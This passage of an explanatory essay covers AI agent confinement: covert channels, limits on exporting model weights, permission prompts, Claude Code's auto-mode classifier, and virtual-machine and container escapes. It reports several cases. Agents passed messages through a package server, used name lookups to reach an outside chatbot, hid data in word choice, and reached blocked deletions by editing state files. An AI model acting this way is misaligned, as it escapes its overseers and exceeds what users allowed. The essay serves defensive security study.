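| An encryption key | 512 | 8.5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| A letter of 4,000 characters | 32,000 | 9 hours | 5 minutes |
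| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

A rate limit therefore protects only large secrets. The guideline was written with documents in mind, but even a document leaks quickly at these rates. Millen noted that the most valuable information on a computer is probably its encryption key, and asked how long the key would stay secret if it leaked at even one bit per second.

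Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, doubted that many security officers cared how quickly a secret leaked rather than whether it leaked. They argued that slowing a channel or adding noise mostly makes spies wait longer for their answers. If a channel carries one bit every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of the bits wrong, a spy can have the answer to a yes-or-no question sent repeatedly and be 99% sure of it after about five hours.

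They allowed some exceptions, such as military information that will no longer be secret by the time it leaks. For most other systems, they recommended that each processor handle only one level of secrecy, and that different levels share only disks and network connections designed for the purpose. Processors were too expensive in 1973 for anyone to suggest this lightly, but they are much cheaper now. An organization that runs its most sensitive work on a separate machine avoids most of the channels described above.

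### Bandwidth limits on model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold its weights. Because the weights are large, a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which security systems could notice and block. Anthropic eventually wants to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its network.

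These limits apply to ordinary network connections, but the arithmetic is the same as for covert channels, and it favors the defender. A limit of about 250,000 bits per second would make a terabyte take a year to send. That rate is 2,500 times what the Orange Book called high, and enough to send a 512-bit key in two thousandths of a second. A thief who compressed the weights, or found several exits with separate limits, would need less time. The limits also only delay a theft, so they are of little use unless somebody notices it in progress.

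Anthropic has been fairly modest about its bandwidth limits. In its full report from May 2025, it called them preliminary and experimental, and said one benefit of introducing them was having to find out how data was leaving its systems. In February 2026 it described its weights as "multi-terabyte" and said the limits made large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. It did not count the most capable state attackers among those it could stop. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, lists bandwidth limits among ten controls on the weights. Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten.

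Other controls on the February list suit small secrets better. Staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which limits how long a stolen login works, though at one bit per second a 512-bit secret could leak in under nine minutes. Anthropic's systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials, so a thief who copies a key can't use it for those operations from elsewhere.

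Anthropic has also considered Lampson's total isolation, but for whole networks instead of single programs. It said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. By May 2026, according to its safety roadmap, initial discussions had left it skeptical that this was feasible within one to two years. It then built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and in October it said it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A model that serves customers can't be totally isolated, though, because it has to send them its answers.

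### Answers as a channel

Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate the bill in advance, but nobody who needs an AI agent can calculate its answer in advance. If a paragraph has 20 places where either of two words would do, the choices can carry 20 hidden bits without readers noticing anything odd, and 26 such paragraphs can carry a 512-bit key.

An agent that has read confidential data can leak it by writing to anyone other than the person who supplied it, in an email, a public comment or even a web search. An answer that goes only to that person is not a leak. Designers can limit how much information gets out by restricting the agent's output to a fixed set of values instead of natural language. A yes-or-no answer, as in FIDES, carries at most one bit, and a choice from eight values carries at most three. An agent restricted this way can report whether an email is urgent,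 but it can't write the reply.

Anthropic has a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Such a check could make it harder for an intruder to smuggle out other data disguised as outputs. It would not catch a message that the model hid in its choice of words, since those words would still come from the expected weights.

Anthropic also uses rewriting, against a different kind of leak. Competitors can train their own models on Claude's outputs, which copies some of its abilities without access to the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and noticeably improves the copy. Even at 100 kilobytes each, those transcripts would total one gigabyte, a thousandth of a terabyte, so a bandwidth limit designed to protect the weights would hardly slow the attack. Anthropic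 therefore uses a smaller model to replace many of the remarks its model makes between tool calls with shorter paraphrases. In the company's tests, models trained on the paraphrased transcripts gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes its defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. Paraphrasing is possible here because customers don't need the exact wording of those remarks, as they do with the code they asked for.

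Most customers of AI companies don't have confinement in Lampson's sense. The model runs on its owner's computers, so the owner receives the customer's data, and the customer relies on a promise about what happens to it. Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will keep none of their data, which is close to Lampson's condition that a service must have no memory. But Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Its reason is that somebody planning an attack can spread the work over many requests that each look harmless. It says it caught several real attacks only by looking across requests, which a service with no memory can't do.

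### Covert channels when ordinary ones are open

Covert channels are laborious to use. An attacker has to get a Trojan horse into the system, have it find and encode the secret, and run a second program to receive the signal. Proctor and Neumann note that spies may find bribery easier. According to Millen, the question of whether anyone had maliciously tried to use a covert channel was so sensitive that it went unanswered for years, until Bob Morris said "Yes" at a workshop, apparently without giving details.

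The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) sensibly argues that there is little point in studying covert channels where users set their own permissions, because a Trojan horse such as Ben's text editor has easier ways to leak a secret. Covert channels become important once mandatory rules have closed those easier routes. On most computers where people run agents, those routes are still open.

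The agent incidents of 2026 mostly fit this view. The planted file in Claude Cowork sent data out through an approved domain, and OpenAI's agents left one another messages on a package server they were allowed to use. That server acted as a storage channel, which Lampson considered fairly easy to block once identified. Sandboxes have also left open name lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into a network address. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions an OpenAI agent that used them to reach an outside chatbot. In an ordinary agent sandbox, it makes sense to deal with exits like these before caches.

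Covert channels could still become more important for agents than they were for ordinary programs. They used to require rare skill and patience, but Mullen built one in a few days, and an agent that writes software well can try many ideas with little effort. Developers also increasingly have one agent check another's work, and they may want to be sure the two can't communicate. If both run on the same machine, the developers would have to consider everything the agents share, including the processor.

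The most reliable way to protect small secrets, such as the cloud credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise, is to keep them out of the sandbox. When a task requires a key, a proxy outside the sandbox can hold it and add it to approved requests. The agent may still misuse the access while it lasts, but it never has the key, so it can't leak it through any channel.

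## What did phone sandboxes improve, and do permission prompts work?

Phone sandboxes removed most of the ambient authority that programs have on Unix and Windows. A phone app starts with access to little beyond its own files, so a malicious app can do much less harm than a malicious desktop program. Phones, Windows and AI agents have all used permission prompts to grant further access, but these prompts have worked poorly. People approve nearly all of them, and in a large 2026 experiment most people approved a plainly dangerous request.

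### One account per app

Android runs on the Linux kernel, which still compares user numbers much as Unix did in the 1970s. Android's designers gave each app its own user number. Suppose Ann installs Ben's text editor. On her desktop computer, the editor runs under Ann's number and can read every file she owns. On her phone, it might run as user 10,057 and her banking app as user 10,058. The kernel keeps the editor out of the banking app's files just as it would keep Ben out of Ann's files on a shared machine.

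Desktop systems have added some limits of this kind. For example, macOS prompts the user before a program opens the Documents folder. But programs started from a terminal share the terminal's access, and programmers often start agents there.

An Android app needs a permission to reach most things outside its own files. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, worked out how Android 2.2 enforced its 134 permissions. A few, including Internet access, correspond to Unix groups. The app joins the group and the kernel does the checking. For most of the others, the app sends a request to a privileged system process, which looks up the app's permissions before it acts. Nothing in the design forces every function in that process to do the lookup, so the protection depends on programmers having put a check in each place that needs one. (The SELinux rules that Google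 added later limit the system services themselves.)

One user number covers everything inside an app, including libraries from advertising or analytics companies. If Ann lets a weather app use her location, its advertising library can use her location too.

Apple's iOS runs all third-party apps under one user account and relies on a kernel sandbox to keep each app in its own folder. Apple also reviews each app before admitting it to the App Store, and the kernel runs only code with a valid cryptographic signature. The signature also covers the app's special rights, so the app can't give itself more later.

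App review can miss harmful behavior that appears only after approval. In 2013, Apple approved an app in which researchers at Georgia Tech had planted flaws. The researchers then triggered the flaws remotely, which made the app run pieces of its approved code in a new order and do things the reviewers had never seen. The app's signature remained valid because the code had not changed. The sandbox still applied, but at the time it let the app take photographs and send messages without the user noticing.

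The sandbox is the only one of Apple's three protections that carries over easily to agents. An agent writes its commands while it works, so nobody can review and sign them in advance. A company can sign the harness, but that doesn't show that the agent's next command is safe.

### Choosing a file as a way of granting access

A picker lets a user give an app one file or photo, such as a photo to send in a chat, without giving it access to the whole collection.

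1. The app asks the operating system to open the photo picker.
2. The system runs the picker as a separate process. The picker can display all of Ann's photos, but the app can't see what it displays.
3. Ann taps a photo.
4. The system gives the app access to that photo only. If Ann cancels, the app gets nothing.

This is close to Hardy's remedy for the compiler that overwrote a billing file, because Ann's tap both names the photo and permits its use. It also spares Ann a question about security, since she had to choose a photo anyway. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) mentions a proposal by Roesner and colleagues, called user-driven access control, to build permission into actions that users already take. Apple introduced a photo picker of this kind in 2020 and Google in 2022.

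Pickers work well when the user has a particular item in mind, but not for a navigation app that needs the phone's location every few seconds or a spam filter that has to read every message.

Claude Cowork applies the idea to folders. The user selects a folder, and the agent's virtual machine can reach that folder but not the user's other files. Anthropic offers three levels of access to the folder: reading only, reading and writing, or reading and writing without deleting. A folder may contain a link that leads outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking that the destination is inside the folder. If it checked first, the agent could use the link to reach files outside the folder.

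Sharing a folder gives an agent much more access than sharing a photo, and the agent can damage any file in the folder that it is allowed to change. However, Anthropic reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands but do know which folder the work is in.

### How apps got around Android's permissions

*50 Ways to Leak Your Data* (Reardon, Feal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Android apps could get data without their users' permission. The researchers downloaded 252,864 versions of 88,113 apps from the US Google Play store and ran each version for ten minutes on a real phone while software made random taps and swipes. A modified Android system recorded what each app did and sent. The researchers looked for apps that sent protected data they had no permission to read, then reverse-engineered examples to see how they had obtained it.

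| Data | How apps got it without permission | Apps observed sending it |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's permanent identity number | From a hidden file on the shared memory card | 13 |
| The phone's network hardware address | By asking the kernel directly | 42 |
| The Wi-Fi router's address, which can reveal location | From the system's record of nearby network devices | 5 |
| Exact location | From coordinates stored in the user's photos | 1 |

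The hidden files came from libraries made by two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads. When an app containing one of these libraries had permission to read the phone's identity number, the library saved the number to the memory card. Copies of the same library in apps without that permission then read it from there. Lampson had described this kind of storage channel in 1973, and building one took no special skill.

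None of these apps had to break the separation between user accounts. Android checked permissions on the official route to each piece of data, but the same data, or a good substitute, was available elsewhere without a check. This was a failure of complete mediation, so an app could still get the data after the user had refused permission. Reardon and colleagues attribute such gaps to the size and complexity of Android's programming interface. Android 10, released in September 2019, restricted access to permanent phone identifiers and began hiding the locations in photos from apps that lacked a separate permission.

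The table lists at most 61 apps, fewer than one in a thousand of those tested. That is a low estimate, because random tapping doesn't reach every part of an app, and the study covered only location and identifying numbers. Another 12,408 apps contained the Unity game engine's code for getting the network hardware address, though many of them may never have run it.

### Who read the permission lists?

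Least privilege on Android depended first on developers, who had to declare the permissions their apps needed. In their 2011 study, Felt and colleagues built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with the functions it called. About a third of 940 apps requested permissions they didn't use. Of those, more than half requested only one unnecessary permission, and 6% requested more than four. Most developers seemed to be trying to request only what their apps needed, but guessing wrong. Google's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 functions, but the researchers found 1,259 functions that required permissions.

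Users then had to judge the list, which Android at that time showed once, before installation. They could either accept all of it or do without the app. In September 2011 Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users, and the following month they watched 25 others choose and install apps, without telling them that the study was about security. In the survey, about 17% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, 4 of the 24 people whose behavior could be counted looked at them, also 17%. Another ten did not know the list existed.

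Survey participants also had to choose the meanings of three permissions from a list. Only 8 of 302, or 3%, got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Even the researchers had misjudged one permission. After writing the question about the camera, they discovered that any app could view or delete the user's photos without permission, which made all four of their choices correct.

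Some people used the warnings. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Others seem to have given up on the warnings. Ten participants knew about them but ignored them during the study, and three of those ten said without being asked that they used to read them. Android showed warnings for about 90% of apps, so a warning was little help in judging whether a particular app was unusual.

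The 2012 study shows that few people read the list, but not whether they would have objected if they had. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied that question in *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015). They gave 36 people phones that recorded when apps used protected data, collected 27 million data points, and then interviewed the participants about particular requests. At least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request. They considered more than a third of the requests overall invasive and wanted a way to stop them.

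The participants had accepted the apps' permissions, so accepting the list evidently did not mean they agreed with every use. But telling an interviewer that you would block a request has no consequences, while actually blocking it might break an app you need. The study collected about 750,000 data points per participant, which shows why phones can't ask every time. From late 2015, Android asked when an app first needed a sensitive permission, so the user could at least see what the app was trying to do.

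### What Windows prompts changed

Before Windows Vista, most home users ran Windows as administrators, so every program they ran could change the whole system. Vista, released to consumers in 2007, introduced User Account Control, which ran programs with ordinary rights and showed a prompt when one needed more.

In October 2008 Microsoft reported on its Windows 7 engineering blog that users had approved 89% of permission prompts in the original version of Vista and 91% after its first major update. Microsoft worried that users saw so many prompts that they were answering out of habit.

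The prompts had more effect on software companies. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, and the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell from about 775,000 to about 168,000. Developers were changing their programs to work without administrator rights. David Cross, a Microsoft product manager, told a conference in April 2008 that the feature was meant "to annoy users", which would put pressure on developers. By that standard, the prompts succeeded even if nobody read them. The pressure that an agent's permission prompts put on developers is less useful, because the easiest way to remove the prompts is to let the agent do more without asking.

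### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code originally let the agent read files but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic chose this partly because its users were programmers who could understand the commands. But within weeks it noticed approval fatigue, and its records showed users approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

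A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every request perfectly will approve 99.9% of them. Usage data records what people clicked but not why, so Microsoft's 91% and Anthropic's 97% could come from careful users who mostly get harmless requests.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. A plan describes the work itself, which users care about and probably understand better than the side effects of a single command. But rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't only reflect how closely users pay attention.

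To test whether people notice dangerous permission prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew was a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after at least 50 other prompts.

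This is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. People who got through 50 prompts may also have been faster and less careful from the start. But even the early figure means about five in six testers approved a command they should have refused.

Outside the experiment, many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules allowed almost any program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

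Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a less worrying account of experienced users. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets these differences as users moving from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

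That is plausible, though the figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who kept using Claude Code may have differed from the start. An interruption also doesn't show that the person noticed the problem in time. Watching works reasonably well for a bad edit, which the user can undo, but if the agent has already sent a file to a stranger, interrupting it won't get the file back. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones.

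A sandbox reduces permission prompts by setting limits in advance. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why Claude Code's sandbox restricts both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it could read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to reach the network. The sandboxed agent needs approval only to go beyond its limits, which Anthropic found cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. But unlike a prompt, the sandbox still enforces its limits when nobody is paying attention.

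### Letting another model approve

Anthropic's other response to approval fatigue is auto mode, in which a second model makes most of the approval decisions instead of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it worked at launch.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user. Claude Code ignores the user's very broad rules while auto mode is on.
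2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

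The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans the tools' output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

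In a test on 52 real overeager actions by agents at Anthropic, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. People had either refused these actions or discovered them later, so the test includes no mistakes that went unnoticed. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Stricter rules about file access would not correct this mistake, because the agent may need the same access for work the user did request.

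The classifier's 17% miss rate also applies to each action, so the chance that at least one overeager action gets through can rise as an agent tries more of them. If an agent tries two different ones and the misses are independent, that chance is 31%. In practice the misses are probably not independent, but an agent that keeps looking for another route after a block gives the classifier more chances to be wrong.

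*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that were deliberately vague about how much the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what was allowed. Ji, Li and colleagues point out that such tasks are much harder than ordinary use, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17%.

Their explanation, which is more worrying than the total, is that 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. The apps in the Android study had also used an unchecked route to something that Android protected elsewhere. Even when actions did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those it should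 have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of an upload is public. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the company had shown to the 1,053 testers. The classifier was clearly better than the testers at spotting danger, and it did not get worse during a long session. But these commands were obviously dangerous, and an overeager action can look like reasonable work.

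Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, found that none of its 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks turned off and no extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. The attacks had also been developed against an older model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had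 solved the problem.

Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment with the testers, because an engineer who checks one planned change to a database is in a very different position from someone answering a fiftieth prompt. Anthropic also describes the classifier as one layer of defense inside a sandbox. A user who replaces the sandbox with auto mode relies on a model's judgment for every action that the sandbox would have made impossible.

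### An assistant that works across apps

Phones isolate apps on the assumption that most apps seldom need one another's data, but an AI assistant may need data from several apps for a single request. To arrange a lift from the airport, it might read a friend's email, look at Ann's calendar and order a taxi.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an Android app generally has one purpose, so its developer can declare in advance what it needs. For a general assistant, that list would have to include everything. If Ann grants everything, the kernel will still keep the taxi app out of her email, but the assistant will have access to both. Text planted in the taxi app could cause the assistant to copy her email into a message to the driver. The Baidu and Salmonads libraries could pass data between two apps only if both contained cooperating code, but an assistant could do it by mistake,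 between apps whose developers have never heard of each other.

It is also hard to limit an assistant that works by tapping the screen as a person would, because the same permission to tap lets it like a photo or send money. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for web browsers that checks the messages the browser sends to websites rather than checking the agent's clicks. It can tell a payment from a comment, provided the website's developers specify what the messages mean. A phone could do something similar if apps offered the assistant specific functions, such as "find a calendar entry" or "request a taxi", and the phone checked each call.

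The system would still have to decide which functions a request needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared models that predict permissions from a description of the task. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for the purpose, withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku, given only a few examples, did so in 11%, but the unneeded permissions it granted left more risk. Android developers in 2011 could request extra permissions when unsure, because a missing permission broke the app and an unneeded one did no visible harm. Designers of assistants will be tempted to grant extra permissions too.

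Per-app isolation can probably still work with such assistants if their access is temporary and narrow. Ann could choose the friend's email with a picker, so the assistant could read that message but not the rest of her inbox. If she had to choose every item herself, though, she would be doing much of the assistant's work. It seems more practical to use pickers for the most private collections, let the assistant call harmless functions freely, and ask Ann to approve the finished plan before it spends money or sends anything. She would then answer one question about a taxi at a particular time and price, which she can judge much better than a request to access her calendar.

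## How well do virtual machines and containers hold hostile code?

A virtual machine usually holds hostile code better than a container does, because it exposes less for the code to attack. But it is far from escape-proof. Most virtual machines include software that imitates disks, displays and network cards, and testers and attackers have been finding weaknesses in such software since the 1970s. In 2026, AI models began finding them too, at little cost.

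### How a hypervisor works

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine has its own complete operating system, called the guest. IBM developed the idea in the 1960s. Its product VM/370 gave every user a "seemingly separate and independent" computer, as Creasy puts it in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System*.

A guest's kernel contains instructions that control the hardware, but the hypervisor can't let that kernel control the real hardware. The hypervisor therefore usually runs the guest's kernel with the processor's privileged-state bit off.

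1. The guest's kernel wants to confine a process to the 10,000 locations that start at 40,000, so it tries to load those numbers into the base and bound register.
2. Only privileged code may load that register. The processor stops the instruction and hands control to the hypervisor, which is called a trap.
3. The hypervisor checks that the request fits within the virtual machine's 50,000 locations. It then loads a base of 140,000 and a bound of 10,000.
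4. The guest's kernel resumes as if its own instruction had worked.

Ordinary instructions, such as additions, run directly on the processor at full speed.

This method depends on the trap in step 2. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg identified a condition under which the method is certain to succeed. They called an instruction sensitive if it can change the processor's mode or the memory available to a program, or if its result depends on either of those. An instruction is privileged if it works in privileged mode and traps otherwise. They proved that if every sensitive instruction is privileged, the machine can support a hypervisor. Programs in the virtual machine will then behave as they would on real hardware, apart from timing and the amount of memory, and can't reach anything the hypervisor hasn't given them. The PDP-10, a popular computer of the time, failed the condition because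 its instruction for returning to user mode didn't trap.

Processor designers paid the theorem little attention, which is why the Cooperative Computing Lab titled its piece *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*. In *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, Robin and Irvine (2000) checked all of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions and found 17 that were sensitive but didn't trap. Some of these let any program read where the processor keeps its memory and interrupt tables. If a guest's kernel used one, it would get the location of the real table instead of its own, and the hypervisor couldn't correct the result because the instruction didn't trap.

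VMware nevertheless began selling a hypervisor for such processors in 1999. It replaced the troublesome instructions in the guest's kernel as the guest ran, which worked but added complicated code to the part that everybody had to trust. Intel and AMD began adding hardware support for hypervisors in 2005. *Security and Performance Trade-Offs in I/O Operations for Virtual Machine Monitors* (Karger and Safford, 2008) describes this support as essentially a ring −1, one level more privileged than ring 0.

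Popek and Goldberg simplified their proof by assuming that the computer had no input or output instructions, and most of the trouble with hypervisors has come from input and output. Millen's proof about the MITRE kernel similarly left out free disk space, which is where the leak was.

### VM/370 and the problem of devices

Donovan and Madnick (1975), in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, argued that VM/370 was more secure than a conventional system because it had three levels instead of two. A malicious program that took over its guest's kernel would gain only a virtual machine and would still have to defeat the hypervisor. In 1973 they pointed out that hypervisors tend to be shorter and simpler than operating systems, and so should contain fewer mistakes.

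Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips of IBM tested this by trying to break into VM/370, and published the results in 1976. Most of the weaknesses they found involved input and output. They also concluded that VM/370's relatively simple design was its best protection, which supports Donovan and Madnick's second argument.

IBM's mainframes handled input and output through channels, which were small computers in their own right. A guest wrote a list of steps for the channel, called a channel program, and started it with one privileged instruction. The hypervisor trapped that instruction, rewrote the list so that it referred only to the guest's own memory and disks, and started the new version. Karger and Safford mention one security problem with this. A channel program could modify itself while it ran, after the hypervisor had finished rewriting it, so early hypervisors banned programs that did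 so. (Multics's argument validator had the same difficulty with pointers that changed after the check.)

Still, one mechanism covered every disk and network connection, which kept the hypervisor small. Personal computers had no channels, and their many devices had little in common. The developers of Xen, a widely used hypervisor, avoided writing drivers for them all by running a complete copy of Linux in a privileged virtual machine, which handled devices for the others. KVM, another hypervisor, is part of the Linux kernel.

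Karger and Safford argue that a hypervisor can be expected to provide better isolation than a kernel mainly because it can be much smaller. Karger, who had helped break into Multics 35 years earlier, thought a hypervisor loses this advantage if it relies on an entire operating system to share the devices, because that operating system is then part of the trusted computing base, wherever it runs. Some hypervisors, such as the VAX security kernel, did meet a higher standard, but they were not the ones people bought for PCs.

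The safest arrangement is for each guest to have its own disk and network card. A shared display is much harder to secure because its driver handles unencrypted images from every guest. In 2008, display drivers were often 2 to 3 megabytes of proprietary code that a hypervisor's developers couldn't easily change.

### Escapes through emulated devices

Most hypervisors also offer emulated devices, which are programs on the host that behave like hardware. An emulated disk controller, for example, lets the guest use the driver it already has. But the emulator has to interpret whatever the guest sends, and a hostile guest can send anything. The chapter *Virtual Machine escape* notes that QEMU, the program that supplies emulated devices for KVM and often for Xen, is written in C and can have all the usual memory errors. The chapter opens with a 2009 escape from VMware through a flaw in the emulated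 display.

In May 2015 a security company disclosed VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller. The faulty code dated from 2004. Few people still used floppy disks, but many products gave each new virtual machine a floppy drive by default, and on some systems the controller's code stayed active even after an administrator removed the drive. Normal use did not expose the flaw, as Saltzer and Schroeder had warned.

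In March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, fixed three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. One was in a virtual device that guests use to communicate with the host, another was in a feature for sharing folders, and only the third was in the hypervisor's core. Two months later, contestants at a hacking competition demonstrated more flaws in VMware's products. These were in the virtual network adapter, the virtual storage controller and the same communication device.

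Nearly half a century after the VM/370 study, the weak spot was largely the same. Dividing up memory is fairly simple for a hypervisor, and modern processors handle much of it. Imitating a piece of hardware is harder, because its behavior may take hundreds of pages to describe and was never designed with a hostile operating system in mind.

### Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

A container is a group of processes that run on the host's kernel rather than one of their own. The kernel hides other processes and files from them and limits how much memory and processor time they use. Containers take few resources to run and are convenient for packaging software, but every program in one can make requests, called system calls, directly to the host's kernel. Linux offers more than 300 system calls. Container software normally blocks some of them, but a flaw in the code behind any of the others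 may let a hostile program escape.

The software that sets up the container can also have flaws. Docker and many other products use a small program called runc for this. In November 2025 its developers disclosed three flaws in the step where runc covers up sensitive kernel files so that the container can't use them. An attacker with some control over the container's configuration could interfere with that step and take over the host. These were again check-then-use flaws, and runc has to run with high privileges because it builds the boundary.

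gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, written in a language that prevents most memory errors. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that those few calls can reach.

Firecracker, which Amazon released the same year, instead makes the virtual machine smaller. It uses KVM to separate memory and processors, but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of code. QEMU had more than 1.4 million when Amazon's engineers counted in 2020. Firecracker has no floppy drive or display, and emulates little beyond a disk, a network card and a few simple connections.

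*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives approximate start-up times for several kinds of sandbox. The process sandbox in the table is a program such as bubblewrap, which restricts a command without giving it a separate kernel or a packaged set of files.

| | What hostile code can attack directly | Start-up | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, through every call the sandbox allows | 30 ms | Little control over which sites a program contacts |
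| Docker container | The host's kernel and the set-up software | 300 ms | Somebody has to build and maintain images |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then a few of the host's system calls | 200 ms | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work |
| Firecracker | KVM, a few emulated devices | 100 ms | Needs hardware support and a second kernel |

Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. At 40 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would add 12 seconds of waiting. Wang and Zheng's own process sandbox, Sandlock, starts in about 6 milliseconds, which would add only a quarter of a second. (Wang works for the company that develops it.) But they assume that the host's kernel has no exploitable flaws, while gVisor and Firecracker take longer to start but protect against such flaws. A developer can also start one virtual machine and use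 it for a whole session, which limits the delay to one start-up but lets each command affect later ones.

gVisor's compatibility has improved. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three agents in it along with web browsers, a chat server and the models themselves, and needed only a few workarounds. They even ran Docker inside gVisor. An agent could be root in its sandbox, because root there has no special power over the host.

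Their demonstration also shows a limit of all four kinds of sandbox, which don't stop an agent from sending out data over a network it is allowed to use. One agent took a screenshot but couldn't display it in its chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and replied with the link. The picture showed only gVisor's website, but gVisor would also have let through a screenshot of a confidential document.

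None of these boundaries reliably stops leaks through the processor's cache, either. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* recommends small virtual machines as the boundary for agents, but adds that they must be combined with networks that are closed by default, credentials kept outside the machine, and monitoring.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses three kinds of boundary for its products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The code can't touch the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. But Claude also can't work on the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

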